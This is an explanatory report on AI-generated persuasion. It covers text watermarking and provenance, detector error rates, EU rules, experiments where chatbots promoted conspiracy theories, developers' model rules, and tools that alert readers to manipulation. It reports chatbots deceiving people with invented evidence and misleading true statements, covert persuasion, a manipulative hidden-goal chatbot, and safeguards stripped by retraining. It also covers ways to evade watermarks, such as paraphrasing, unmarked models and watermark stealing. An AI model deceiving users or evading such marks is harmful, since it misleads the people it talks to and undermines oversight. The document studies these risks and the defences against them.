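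A false-positive rate of 1% is also much higher than 3 in 100,000. On a bell curve, it corresponds to a threshold of about 2.3 instead of 4. If OpenAI's score behaves roughly like the *z*-score, raising the threshold to 4 would cut detection of the 200-token passages from 80% to about 20%. For texts of this length, OpenAI probably can't build a detector that both finds most marked passages and is safe to use for accusing individuals.

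Edits can do more damage to a watermark that depends on several preceding tokens. If the watermark at each token depends on the four before it, changing one token can disrupt it at up to five positions, so replacing every fifth token could in principle erase it. But real edits tend to cluster and leave long stretches untouched. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of Claude's watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it.

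A correct detection can still mislead, because the watermark attaches to any words the model chooses, even when someone else supplied the ideas. If a lawyer uses Claude to translate a witness statement, the translation carries the watermark even though the account is the witness's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press officers who draft a release themselves and have Claude tidy it up. If Claude corrects only a few commas, there may be too little of its own wording to detect, but Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

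### Signed records and why text loses them

A signed record can contain more information than a watermark. The main standard, C2PA, comes from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. AI companies, camera makers and photo-editing programs use it. To sign a file, software computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the content. It places the hash in a record with details such as which program produced the file and when, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature against the signer's public certificate and recompute the hash. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the content is exactly what the signer signed.

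A forger can't produce a valid signature without the private key, so a matching signature is much stronger evidence of origin than a high watermark score. A missing signature means very little because, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges, people can strip the record from a file, and uploads, screenshots and format changes can destroy it by accident.

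Until recently the standard dealt mainly with media files. According to *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), version 2.3, from December 2025, extended it to the output of language models by adding signed records for unstructured text. Someone who copies a paragraph from a signed article still usually copies only the text, without the record. Software can encode a record as invisible characters within the text, but websites and messaging apps may remove them. Even if the record survived, a single paragraph wouldn't match the hash of the whole article. Anthropic attaches signed records to files that Claude produces, such as images, and relies on the watermark for text.

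Signed records are better at proving that a text is genuine than at identifying AI-generated text. If a newspaper signed its articles, readers could check a suspicious quotation against the signed original, and a fabricated article would lack the newspaper's signature. But a signature only identifies who signed a text and doesn't show whether it is true. Loth and colleagues cite the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, on this "validity gap". They also warn that details in signed records, such as an author's name or location, could endanger activists and whistleblowers.

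### Detectors that judge by style

According to Anthropic, commercial detectors such as Pangram look for phrasing habits common in AI text, such as frequent use of the word "quietly". They don't have the AI companies' watermark keys, but their great advantage is that they can examine text from any model, including one without a watermark.

Developers have to measure a detector's false-alarm rate on samples of human writing, because people can easily write in a style that resembles a chatbot's and no formula predicts how often they will. For a watermark, developers can calculate at least a rough rate in advance, because someone writing without the key can match it only by luck. A detector's measured rate applies only to writing similar to the samples. A detector tested on newspaper articles might flag far more essays by people who write in a second language and rely on set phrases. It might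 also miss text from a new model with a different style.

OpenAI withdrew its AI-text detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy, Information Age reports. At launch, OpenAI had said the detector caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. Even a far better detector can produce many false accusations if humans wrote most of the texts it checks.

Suppose 5% of 10,000 texts are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It correctly flags 450 of the 500 AI texts and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 human texts. Of its 545 flags, about 83% are right. The general formula for the share of correct flags, where *p* is the share of AI texts, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, is:

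*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on the share of AI texts and on the false-alarm rate.

| AI texts | Detection rate | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% |
| 50% | 90% | 1% | 99% |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 49% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.1% | 98% |

If 5% of texts were AI-written, only about 13% of flags from OpenAI's old detector would have been right, based on the rates OpenAI reported. Even if 83% of flags were right, about one in six flagged writers would be innocent, which is far too many if a flag alone can lead to a failed course or a lost job. *TextSeal* (2026) likewise points out that a false positive from a watermark detector can amount to a wrongful accusation. A flag is much more useful as a reason to look for other evidence, such as drafts, or when other evidence has already made AI use likely.

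### What the Code asks of providers

The Code of Practice asks providers to combine at least two kinds of machine-readable mark for most content. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), this is because no single technique yet meets all the law's requirements. But the Code accepts a watermark alone for free-form text, since such text can't carry metadata.

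Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) adds that providers must watermark only text longer than 200 tokens. This limit makes technical sense because short texts contain too few word choices for a reliable signal. But most social media comments and campaign text messages are shorter than that. A chatbot that wrote as briefly as the elite debaters described earlier could persuade people with messages too short to require a watermark.

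Providers can also log what their models write and check suspicious text against those logs. According to the law firm PLMJ, the Code describes logging as more suitable for text than for images or sound, but insufficient without other marks. Providers could use a log to identify even a short message, but they would have to store users' conversations or fingerprints of them.

Under the Code, providers should also offer a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge. Regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups must have free access without volume limits. Each company's detector currently recognises only that company's watermark. By 2 February 2027, providers must make their detectors interoperable, for example through a shared access point or a label in the content that software can read to identify which detector to use.

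Interoperability can increase false positives if it means running every detector on every text. If a fact-checker runs a human-written article through ten detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is nearly 10%. A shared system would need stricter thresholds, which would miss more watermarked text.

For now, ordinary readers can't check most text themselves. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes its text detector as a private preview for eligible organisations and for companies that have to verify their own output. OpenAI grants access to researchers and expert organisations case by case, citing the risk of errors. Google told developers on its forum that it had no public tool for checking text from its hosted Gemini models. Restricting access also improves security, because a public detector would let anyone keep editing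 a text until the mark disappeared.

It also makes companies' claims hard to verify from outside. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to confirm Claude's watermark in September 2026 without the key. In the final version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote out a 40-digit number and then chose one of four fruits. Since the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, changing the number's last digit should change which fruit the model favours.

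Ten earlier versions had found nothing, but this one found a clear shift in Fable and none in two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than for others. This broke a rule that Desyatirikov had planned in advance, so the verdict under that plan was "inconclusive".

After Anthropic began marking the other two models, one of them showed a similar shift without any refusals. A watermark is therefore the most likely explanation, but Desyatirikov also found a shift of the same size in an unmarked open model. A regulator who wants to check a company's claims will probably need access to the company's key or detector.

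### Text that carries no mark

The European Commission's list of 95 signatories to the Code's section on marking includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, and the Commission also names Google. xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. They may still mark their text, and the law applies to them in Europe whether or not they sign.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a bigger problem for watermarking. The watermarks described here are applied when the model picks a token, and the operator of a downloaded model controls that step. Google offers an open-source version of SynthID-Text for such models, but operators have to switch it on and manage their own keys, which a covert influence operation has no reason to do.

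Even the large companies' services don't watermark all the text they produce. OpenAI planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text only in the EU. Customers who connect their software to its models through the API get a watermark only if they ask for one. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, notes that the United States has no federal requirement to watermark AI content. A campaign that used OpenAI's API to write messages to American voters could therefore leave them unmarked. Anthropic marks text from its supported models worldwide, but a campaign could paraphrase that text with a model that doesn't watermark its output.

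Someone could also use a watermark to discredit a genuine text. A politician might have Claude translate a leaked memo into another language and back, circulate the result, and point to the watermark as evidence that the memo is fake. With more effort, an attacker could try to learn enough of the pattern to imitate it, which is called watermark stealing. Anthropic describes a detected mark as a signal that is "not fully conclusive".

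Like visible labels, watermarks indicate only a text's origin. Claude's watermark looks the same on an accurate correction of a conspiracy theory as on an article promoting the theory.

### Finding coordinated campaigns

Defenders of these tools can reply that platforms and investigators don't need certainty about any single text. OpenAI argues that provenance information helps platforms decide what to do about content and journalists assess sources. Even a weak detector is useful to a platform that suspects a network of fake accounts, because the platform can examine hundreds of posts together.

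Suppose 500 accounts share the same links within minutes of each other, and each has posted one long comment. If people wrote all the comments, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 5. If an AI wrote them with a watermark and the operators then changed a quarter of the words, the detector would flag about 85, assuming the 17% detection rate from OpenAI's test. This evidence is too weak to justify accusing any individual account, but 85 flags in a group of 500 are far too many to be explained by false positives alone.

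An investigator with the key can also combine comments that are too short to test separately. In the green-list method, a 60-token comment with 55% green tokens has a *z*-score of only about 0.8. A hundred such comments together score about 7.7, as long as the investigator counts repeated phrases only once. This works only if the provider watermarks short posts, which the Code doesn't require.

A shared watermark doesn't by itself prove coordination, since hundreds of real supporters might each use the same chatbot to improve their posts. Claude's watermark contains no information about the user, so it can't be used to link two accounts to one operator. The evidence of coordination has to come from behaviour, such as the timing of the posts, while the watermark is evidence that an AI was probably involved. The provider might be able to find the account that generated the text by searching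 its logs.

Loth and colleagues also think detection has to move from individual texts to the behaviour of groups of accounts. They expect automated systems to tailor their content to evade detectors, and they describe a shift from abundant content to abundant coordination, because running a campaign no longer takes many people. The experts they surveyed were sceptical of purely technical detection tools and preferred provenance standards and regulation. A careful operator will use an unmarked model and vary the accounts' wording and timing, which leaves the platform with much weaker evidence from both the text and the accounts' behaviour.

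## Limits built into the model that writes

Developers can train or instruct a model to refuse misleading tasks or to argue only from accurate facts. These limits act before a text is written, whereas a watermark only identifies it afterwards. In one set of experiments, a short instruction to be accurate cut an AI's success at promoting conspiracy theories by about 60%, with little effect on its success at debunking them. But the AI could still mislead people with true statements, and whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can omit the one about accuracy.

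### Arguing for and against the same theories

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 then chatted with an AI, which the researchers randomly instructed to argue for or against the theory. Starting with uncertain people made the comparison fair, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways.

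The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first used a version that the research group FAR.AI had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards, and the second used the standard model. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The third also used the standard model, but the researchers withdrew that permission and added a truth constraint, an instruction to always use accurate and truthful arguments. A separate AI with web access checked the factual claims. In the table, false claims are those that scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

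| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Belief after arguments for | False claims | Belief after arguments against | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, with truth constraint | 818 | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

The checking AI rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for something false. Without the truth constraint, promoting a theory was on average no less persuasive than debunking one. Debunking had an advantage only in producing large changes of mind. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion.

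OpenAI's own safeguards made almost no difference. GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the relevant conversations, with or without them.

### Refusals and weaker arguments

With the truth constraint, the AI didn't try to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Often it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the other 85.2%, the AI did argue for the theory, but its arguments were only 64% as effective as the standard model's, which implies a rise of about 7.6 points. Together these figures give

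0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points,

close to the measured 4.6. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the refusals, but their own figures suggest that the weaker arguments mattered about as much. If the AI had never refused, the weaker arguments alone would have cut the rise from 11.9 points to 7.6. The refusals removed roughly another 3. The split is approximate, partly because the AI probably refused most often when a theory had little evidence behind it, which left it with the easier cases.

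The comparison between the second and third experiments has other weaknesses. The researchers changed two things at once, so some of the effect may come from no longer inviting the AI to lie. They also recruited the groups separately, and the average age was 59 in the second experiment and 48 in the third. They hadn't registered the third experiment in advance and call its results exploratory. But within the third experiment, they randomly assigned people to hear arguments for or against, and debunking was more than twice as effective as promotion. Differences between the samples can't easily explain that gap.

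The average number of specific, checkable claims per conversation barely changed, falling from 12.6 to 12.0 across both directions. What the AI was allowed to say still made a large difference, which qualifies the earlier finding that AI persuades through the number of apparent facts it presents.

### Misleading people with true facts

Even without the truth constraint, most of the information the AI gave in favour of conspiracy theories was accurate, so it had ample opportunity for paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A chatbot could tell someone who doubts the Moon landings that NASA erased and reused tapes from Apollo 11, that nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, and that the American government had a strong motive to beat the Soviet Union. All of this is true, but the chatbot would be leaving out the rocks the astronauts brought back, which laboratories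 around the world have studied, and the reflectors they left behind, which observatories still use.

Costello and colleagues separately analysed the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. When the standard model promoted a theory in these conversations, belief rose by 11.5 points, almost the same as its overall average. With the truth constraint, the rise was 5.1 points. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the data, and a more plausible theory might lead both to more accurate claims and to more persuasion. Still, if the persuasion had depended mostly on lies, the most accurate conversations should have been much less persuasive.

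It is then puzzling that an instruction to be accurate weakened the AI's arguments at all. One possible explanation is that the instruction also asked for logical accuracy, so the AI may have added context, admitted gaps in the evidence or drawn weaker conclusions. If so, a developer might reduce paltering further with an instruction that explicitly covers omissions, such as one requiring the AI to mention the best evidence against its case. Costello and colleagues didn't test such an instruction.

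### Four newer models

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. Each model had its developer's normal safeguards and the same permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Tried to promote it | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
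| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused outright in 15.6%, so the people it was supposed to convince ended up believing the theory less. The other three models were more persuasive than GPT-4o had been, perhaps partly because they wrote about twice as much. Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini and was at least as persuasive, which is further evidence that an AI doesn't need to lie constantly to mislead people.

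The contrast between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 shows that a company can build a capable model that mostly won't promote false conspiracy theories, but not that GPT-5.2 could tell false theories from true ones. Because only 2% of the theories were true, a model that argued against every conspiracy theory, including Watergate, would have got nearly the same result. A fair test would need many more true theories.

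Newer models have since replaced all four, and nobody seems to have published the same test on their successors. In the British disclosure experiment from July 2026, a more recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, argued effectively for government policies when told to hide its aim. OpenAI's safeguards may therefore block false content much more reliably than covert persuasion on ordinary political questions.

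### Trust, corrections and sharing

Participants did not reliably notice which AI was misleading them. In the first experiment, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard arguments for their theory, and by 0.37 among people who heard arguments against it. The first group also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative, and considered it no more biased. This may be because the AI was defending an idea they already found half credible. However, in Costello and colleagues' pooled analysis of all four experiments, participants rated the debunking AI 0.23 standard deviations higher. They don't explain the conflict between these results, so it is uncertain whether people prefer the misleading AI.

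Corrections worked well. After the misleading conversations, participants were told that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI then went through the false claims with them. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the misleading conversation. In the second, one participant's belief in a theory that aircraft spray chemicals to control people's behaviour had risen from 49 to 99, and fell to 10 after the correction.

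But people who had heard only the debunking AI ended up lower still, 12.1 points below their starting belief in the first experiment. In the second, their belief fell by 12.9 points, compared with 3.2 points for participants who were misled and then corrected. The correction was a different kind of conversation from the debunking, so the gap may not be a lasting effect of the deception. It does suggest that misleading people and then correcting them is worse than debunking from the start. Every misled participant also received a correction within minutes, which wouldn't happen outside an experiment. And a correction that addresses false claims one by one has less to correct when the AI has misled people mostly with true statements.

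The results on sharing are more encouraging. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, supportive sharing rose by only about 9 points, which could be chance, even though belief rose by more than 20. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. However, a covert influence operation has its own accounts and doesn't depend on its readers to spread the message.

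### What the AI Act bans

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. It applies both to companies that supply a system and to organisations that use one, but only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
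- Someone makes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it too applies only when the harm is significant. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for breaking the labelling rules.

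A chatbot that invented clinical trials to sell a fake cancer treatment would probably meet every condition. The AI in the conspiracy experiments clearly used deception, but a regulator would have to connect the beliefs it changed to a particular harmful decision. Paltering would be harder still to prosecute, because the regulator would have to show that a series of true statements amounted to a deceptive technique. A campaign chatbot that makes a one-sided but accurate case is almost certainly legal. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban distinguish lawful persuasion from manipulation.

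The Act also classifies systems intended to influence elections or people's votes as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties don't apply yet.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

For most conversations, the developer's own rules matter more than the law. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. In the October 2025 version, root rules come first, and nobody outside the company can override them (OpenAI, 2025). Other OpenAI rules rank second, followed by instructions from the customer who builds a product on the model, and then requests from the person using that product. Guidelines that the context alone can override rank last.

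The strength of a truth constraint depends on its place in this ranking. Customers cannot delete a root rule, but in the conspiracy experiments the constraint was in the same set of instructions as the order to promote the theory, so a dishonest customer could have deleted it.

OpenAI's Model Spec restricts manipulation, though it has no root rule that every argument must be accurate and balanced. A red-line principle from 2025 forbids using the models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the red lines and the basic ranking unchanged.

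Two of the five values bear directly on persuasion. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. Customers and users can ask it to take a side, but it should not take one merely because it guesses they want to hear it. Under the new text, the model also should not privately decide what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

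OpenAI started from a stricter position. The defaults in its first Model Spec, from May 2024, included "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). Taken literally, that would have discouraged debunking as much as promotion. The February 2025 version had a narrower rule against helping with targeted manipulation of political views (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). A campaign can therefore ask for a persuasive case for building more homes, but not for messages that exploit the particular fears of one group of voters. Many real requests fall between these two. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the latest version is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases.

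*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. It deals more directly with paltering, since Claude should avoid creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Claude should also influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. The honesty rules cover Claude's sincere assertions, so they don't stop it from writing a persuasive essay for a user who has asked for one and knows what it is. Businesses can customise Claude but can't turn it against the basic interests of the people it talks to.

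Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the month after it published the constitution, but the model's behaviour in the conspiracy experiment is hard to reconcile with these rules. The participants hadn't asked for a one-sided essay, and about 41% of the model's supporting claims were false.

OpenAI likewise acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from such rulebooks and found consistency gaps of up to 20%. Outsiders can test a model against published rules, and only such tests can show whether the model follows them.

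### Persuasion in companies' risk frameworks

Large AI companies also publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, autonomy and help with weapons of mass destruction. It barred the company from releasing a model that still scored "high" in any category after safeguards. GPT-4o scored "medium" on persuasion in 2024, so OpenAI could release it.

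In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would deal with the risk through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. There is a reasonable case for this, since nobody knows at what level persuasive ability becomes catastrophic, and a test of ability alone would count a model as dangerous even if its skill was in debunking. But restrictions on use mostly take effect after release, and a worrying result on persuasion no longer delays a model under the revised framework.

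The conspiracy experiments suggest that this change mattered less than one might expect. OpenAI was tracking persuasion when it released GPT-4o and had stopped by the time it released GPT-5.2, yet GPT-5.2 was far less willing to mislead. A company can evidently limit misleading persuasion even if its framework has no category for it, but the framework then doesn't require the company to do so.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Anthropic's 2024 policy left persuasion out on the grounds that researchers didn't understand it well enough. These choices matter less now because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which is separate from its Code on labelling, requires signatories to assess their most capable models for harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, so it still has to study the risk.

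### Who decides what is accurate

A truth constraint gives a lot of influence to whoever trains the model. One theory participants named was that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which scientists and intelligence agencies still dispute. From February to May 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made, and then it reversed its policy. A similar rule in a widely used model would apply to private conversations as well as public posts, and users might never learn that the model had withheld an argument.

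Models can also be wrong even when their developers are unbiased. Unless a model searches for current evidence, it relies on what it learned in training, so it may reject a true claim about something that happened last week. The experiments also used an AI for fact-checking. Its verdicts tend to match those of professional fact-checkers, but that is less reassuring on questions where experts disagree.

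OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company keeps fixed rules few and leaves most others as defaults. It adds that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, but that its models should not pursue this goal on their own, because the company values people's autonomy and intellectual freedom. This approach limits the influence of the model's own judgement, but it gives customers more room to use the model for one-sided persuasion.

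A developer has to choose between a rule about individual claims and a rule about the overall impression they create. A rule about individual claims requires only a judgement on whether each statement is supported. People can check such judgements, and supporters of an unpopular conclusion can still make their case, but the rule allows paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. A rule about the overall impression would prohibit paltering, but the developer or the model must first decide what the right impression is. That is easy for the Moon landings, much harder for the origin of COVID-19, and impossible for a question such as how much to tax inheritance, where people disagree about values.

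The sensible compromise is probably to forbid the model from inventing evidence on any subject, and to add a stricter rule against misleading overall impressions only where the evidence is overwhelming. On disputed subjects, the model could present the strongest opposing evidence without reaching a verdict. These rules would have prevented much of the deception in the conspiracy experiments, but they would do little about a political chatbot that is accurate but one-sided. A notice disclosing the chatbot's aims deals with that problem better.

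### The cost to legitimate advocacy

Lawyers, charities and political parties all choose facts that support their side. Nobody expects a defence lawyer to make the prosecution's case, because the prosecutor will do it. A model that wrote only balanced texts would be useless to these people, and would put small organisations at a disadvantage against those that can afford professional writers.

Other uses require the model to write false statements. Novelists need dialogue for characters who lie convincingly, and teachers need examples of propaganda. The training chatbot described earlier, which first pretends to support a misconception so that the user can refute it, would break a strict truth constraint in its opening message.

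An exception for requested advocacy solves part of this but is easy to abuse. A student who asks for the best case that a vaccine is dangerous knows the answer is one-sided, but an influence operation can send the same request and post the answer under a false name. OpenAI notes in its 2025 Model Spec that a model used through the API can't detect whether its customer and the eventual reader are different people. It also says that rules for models are poorly suited to stopping spam and scams, because the harm depends on how people use the text afterwards. For those cases, the company relies mainly on monitoring accounts.

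A live chatbot is easier to regulate than a requested essay because the model can recognise instructions to deceive the person it is talking to and refuse them. GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that such refusals are practical, at least for conspiracy theories.

### Models with the safeguards removed

Users can retrain an open-weight model so that it stops refusing. Keeping the weights private doesn't fully prevent this. GPT-4o was never available for download, yet FAR.AI produced a version with almost no safeguards by training it further. Companies that let customers retrain their models have to check the retrained versions as well as the originals.

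A determined propagandist can therefore avoid any limit described here, and removing the safeguards doesn't seem to make the model much less persuasive. The version without them raised belief by 13.6 points, slightly more than the standard model did, though the difference could be due to chance.

The limits are still useful because a propagandist with a modified model needs an audience, and few people answer uninvited messages. People who want advice mostly open a chatbot they already know, or one that a bank, a shop or a news site has built on a major company's model. Limits in that model can stop such a business from using its chatbot to deceive customers. They don't protect people if the company that trains the model wants it to mislead, since that company also writes the limits.

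## A second AI that checks the conversation for the reader

Limits inside a model depend on the company that trains it and the business that writes its instructions. A separate AI could work for the reader instead, checking each of the chatbot's messages for manipulative techniques and alerting the reader when it finds one. In two experiments published in August and October 2026, such alerts made people less likely to go along with a manipulative chatbot. But one checker raised many false alarms, and the other could see the chatbot's own plans, which an outside checker normally couldn't.

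### AI Watchdog

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, describe a checker that appears as an animated dog beside the chat window. The dog barks when the system detects one of five patterns:

- sycophancy, such as hollow flattery
- brand bias, or favouring one product
- claims to human feelings or memories
- "sneaking", or slipping in a topic the user never raised
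- harmful advice, such as ignoring a risk to health or privacy

After each exchange, Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, receives the user's message, the chatbot's reply and definitions of the five patterns, and returns a label. The dog then names the suspected pattern and asks the user a question about the exchange, without recommending a decision.

To test this, the researchers had 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. They scripted ten of the chatbot's 28 replies to use one of the patterns, and each led to a choice that the chatbot was steering. They randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. Everyone could flag replies they found manipulative.

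| Group | Choices that followed the chatbot's steer | Manipulative replies that users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts that users had to answer in writing | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable alerts had a statistically significant effect on people's choices, cutting compliance by 18 percentage points. The reported spread of the data implies a margin of error of about 10 points. Requiring people to write a reply had no detectable extra benefit, though the difference between the two kinds of alert could be due to chance.

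The researchers' planned main outcome was flagging, and no group differed significantly on it. Four in five participants flagged nothing at all. Those who got alerts may have seen no point in flagging what the alerts had already pointed out, but they didn't report more awareness of manipulation afterwards either. Noticing a technique also didn't guarantee resistance to it. Participants flagged claims to human experience more often than any other pattern (14%), yet they followed the accompanying suggestions 73% of the time.

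### A hotel recommendation, step by step

One of the scripted replies shows how the checker works:

1. The user asks where to stay in Paris.
2. The chatbot praises Hotel A in two or three warm sentences as "a boutique gem" and gives Hotel B one plain sentence. Hotel A costs more and has lower ratings on Google, which the user can look up.
3. The classifier compares the reply with its definition of brand bias, which covers an obvious imbalance in length or warmth, and returns that label.
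4. The dog barks, names brand bias and asks, for example, what else the user would want to know about Hotel B.
5. The user answers or dismisses the question, and then chooses a hotel.

Half of the people without help chose Hotel A, compared with 13% of those with dismissable alerts. In groups of 30, that is 15 people versus 4.

The classifier didn't use the ratings, so it would have labelled the reply as brand bias even if Hotel A had been the better hotel and deserved the extra praise. It would probably have missed a reply that praised both hotels equally but left out the building site next to Hotel A. A checker that checks only wording can't detect paltering, and neither can a reader trained to spot surface cues.

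### DISARM

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested a more detailed interface on 488 Americans who asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half used the DISARM interface, and the rest talked to the same chatbot without it.

After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned users that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it used: emotional, cognitive or social. Users who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, how it might work on them and the hidden goal it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation. An earlier version had kept a detailed panel on screen, but the researchers dropped it because pilot participants rarely used it.

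People's beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale with the interface, compared with 15.3 points without it, a reduction of 78% and an effect size of 0.50. Users of the interface trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0) and thought its advice was more biased. They were also less inclined to act on the advice, but this effect was smaller than the drop in trust.

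The reduction is larger than the one from the British notice that disclosed a chatbot's aims, although the chatbots and topics were different. DISARM both revealed the chatbot's hidden goal and tagged individual tactics. The experiment didn't test these separately, so some of the effect may come from revealing the goal rather than from the tags. The experiment also didn't include an honest chatbot, so it can't show whether people would dismiss good advice that was tagged by mistake.

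### How well the checkers detect manipulation

The researchers made the chatbot choose a tactic and a goal before it wrote each reply, and the interface displayed those choices, so DISARM didn't have to detect anything. When they asked a language model to find the tactics from the text alone, it failed. Its agreement with two human annotators was at most 0.11 on the kappa scale, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49. The 78% reduction is therefore an estimate of what a nearly perfect detector could achieve.

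AI Watchdog did have to detect manipulation. Llama's labels matched the script on 92% of turns when the researchers selected it from nine models, and on about 80% in the experiment itself. But the manipulation was easy to spot. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to state invented memories plainly, for example, and the classifier's definition described almost exactly that behaviour. Two human coders also agreed much more closely (kappa 0.78) than in the DISARM study. A company that wanted to steer its customers would probably use subtler manipulation.

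False alarms were common even though the manipulation was obvious. Participants with dismissable alerts received an average of about 8.7 alerts on manipulative replies and 4.1 on other replies, so roughly a third were false. A few of the apparent false alarms may have caught manipulation the researchers hadn't scripted, but human coders found such manipulation in only 2% of the other replies.

A much larger share of the checker's alerts would be false in ordinary use. In the experiment, 36% of the chatbot's replies were manipulative. Suppose the figure in ordinary use is 5%, and the checker still catches 87% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 23% of the rest. Only about 17% of its alerts would then be right, by the formula given earlier for AI-text detectors. Someone who gets five false alarms for every correct one would soon stop reading them.

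Users may also ignore correct alerts. People who got alerts they could dismiss still followed the chatbot's steering more than half of the time. In the DISARM study, 40.5% of users' messages contained no pushback, but this is not a direct measure of ignored alerts, because the researchers counted about eight messages per conversation, which must include some that users sent before the first notice appeared.

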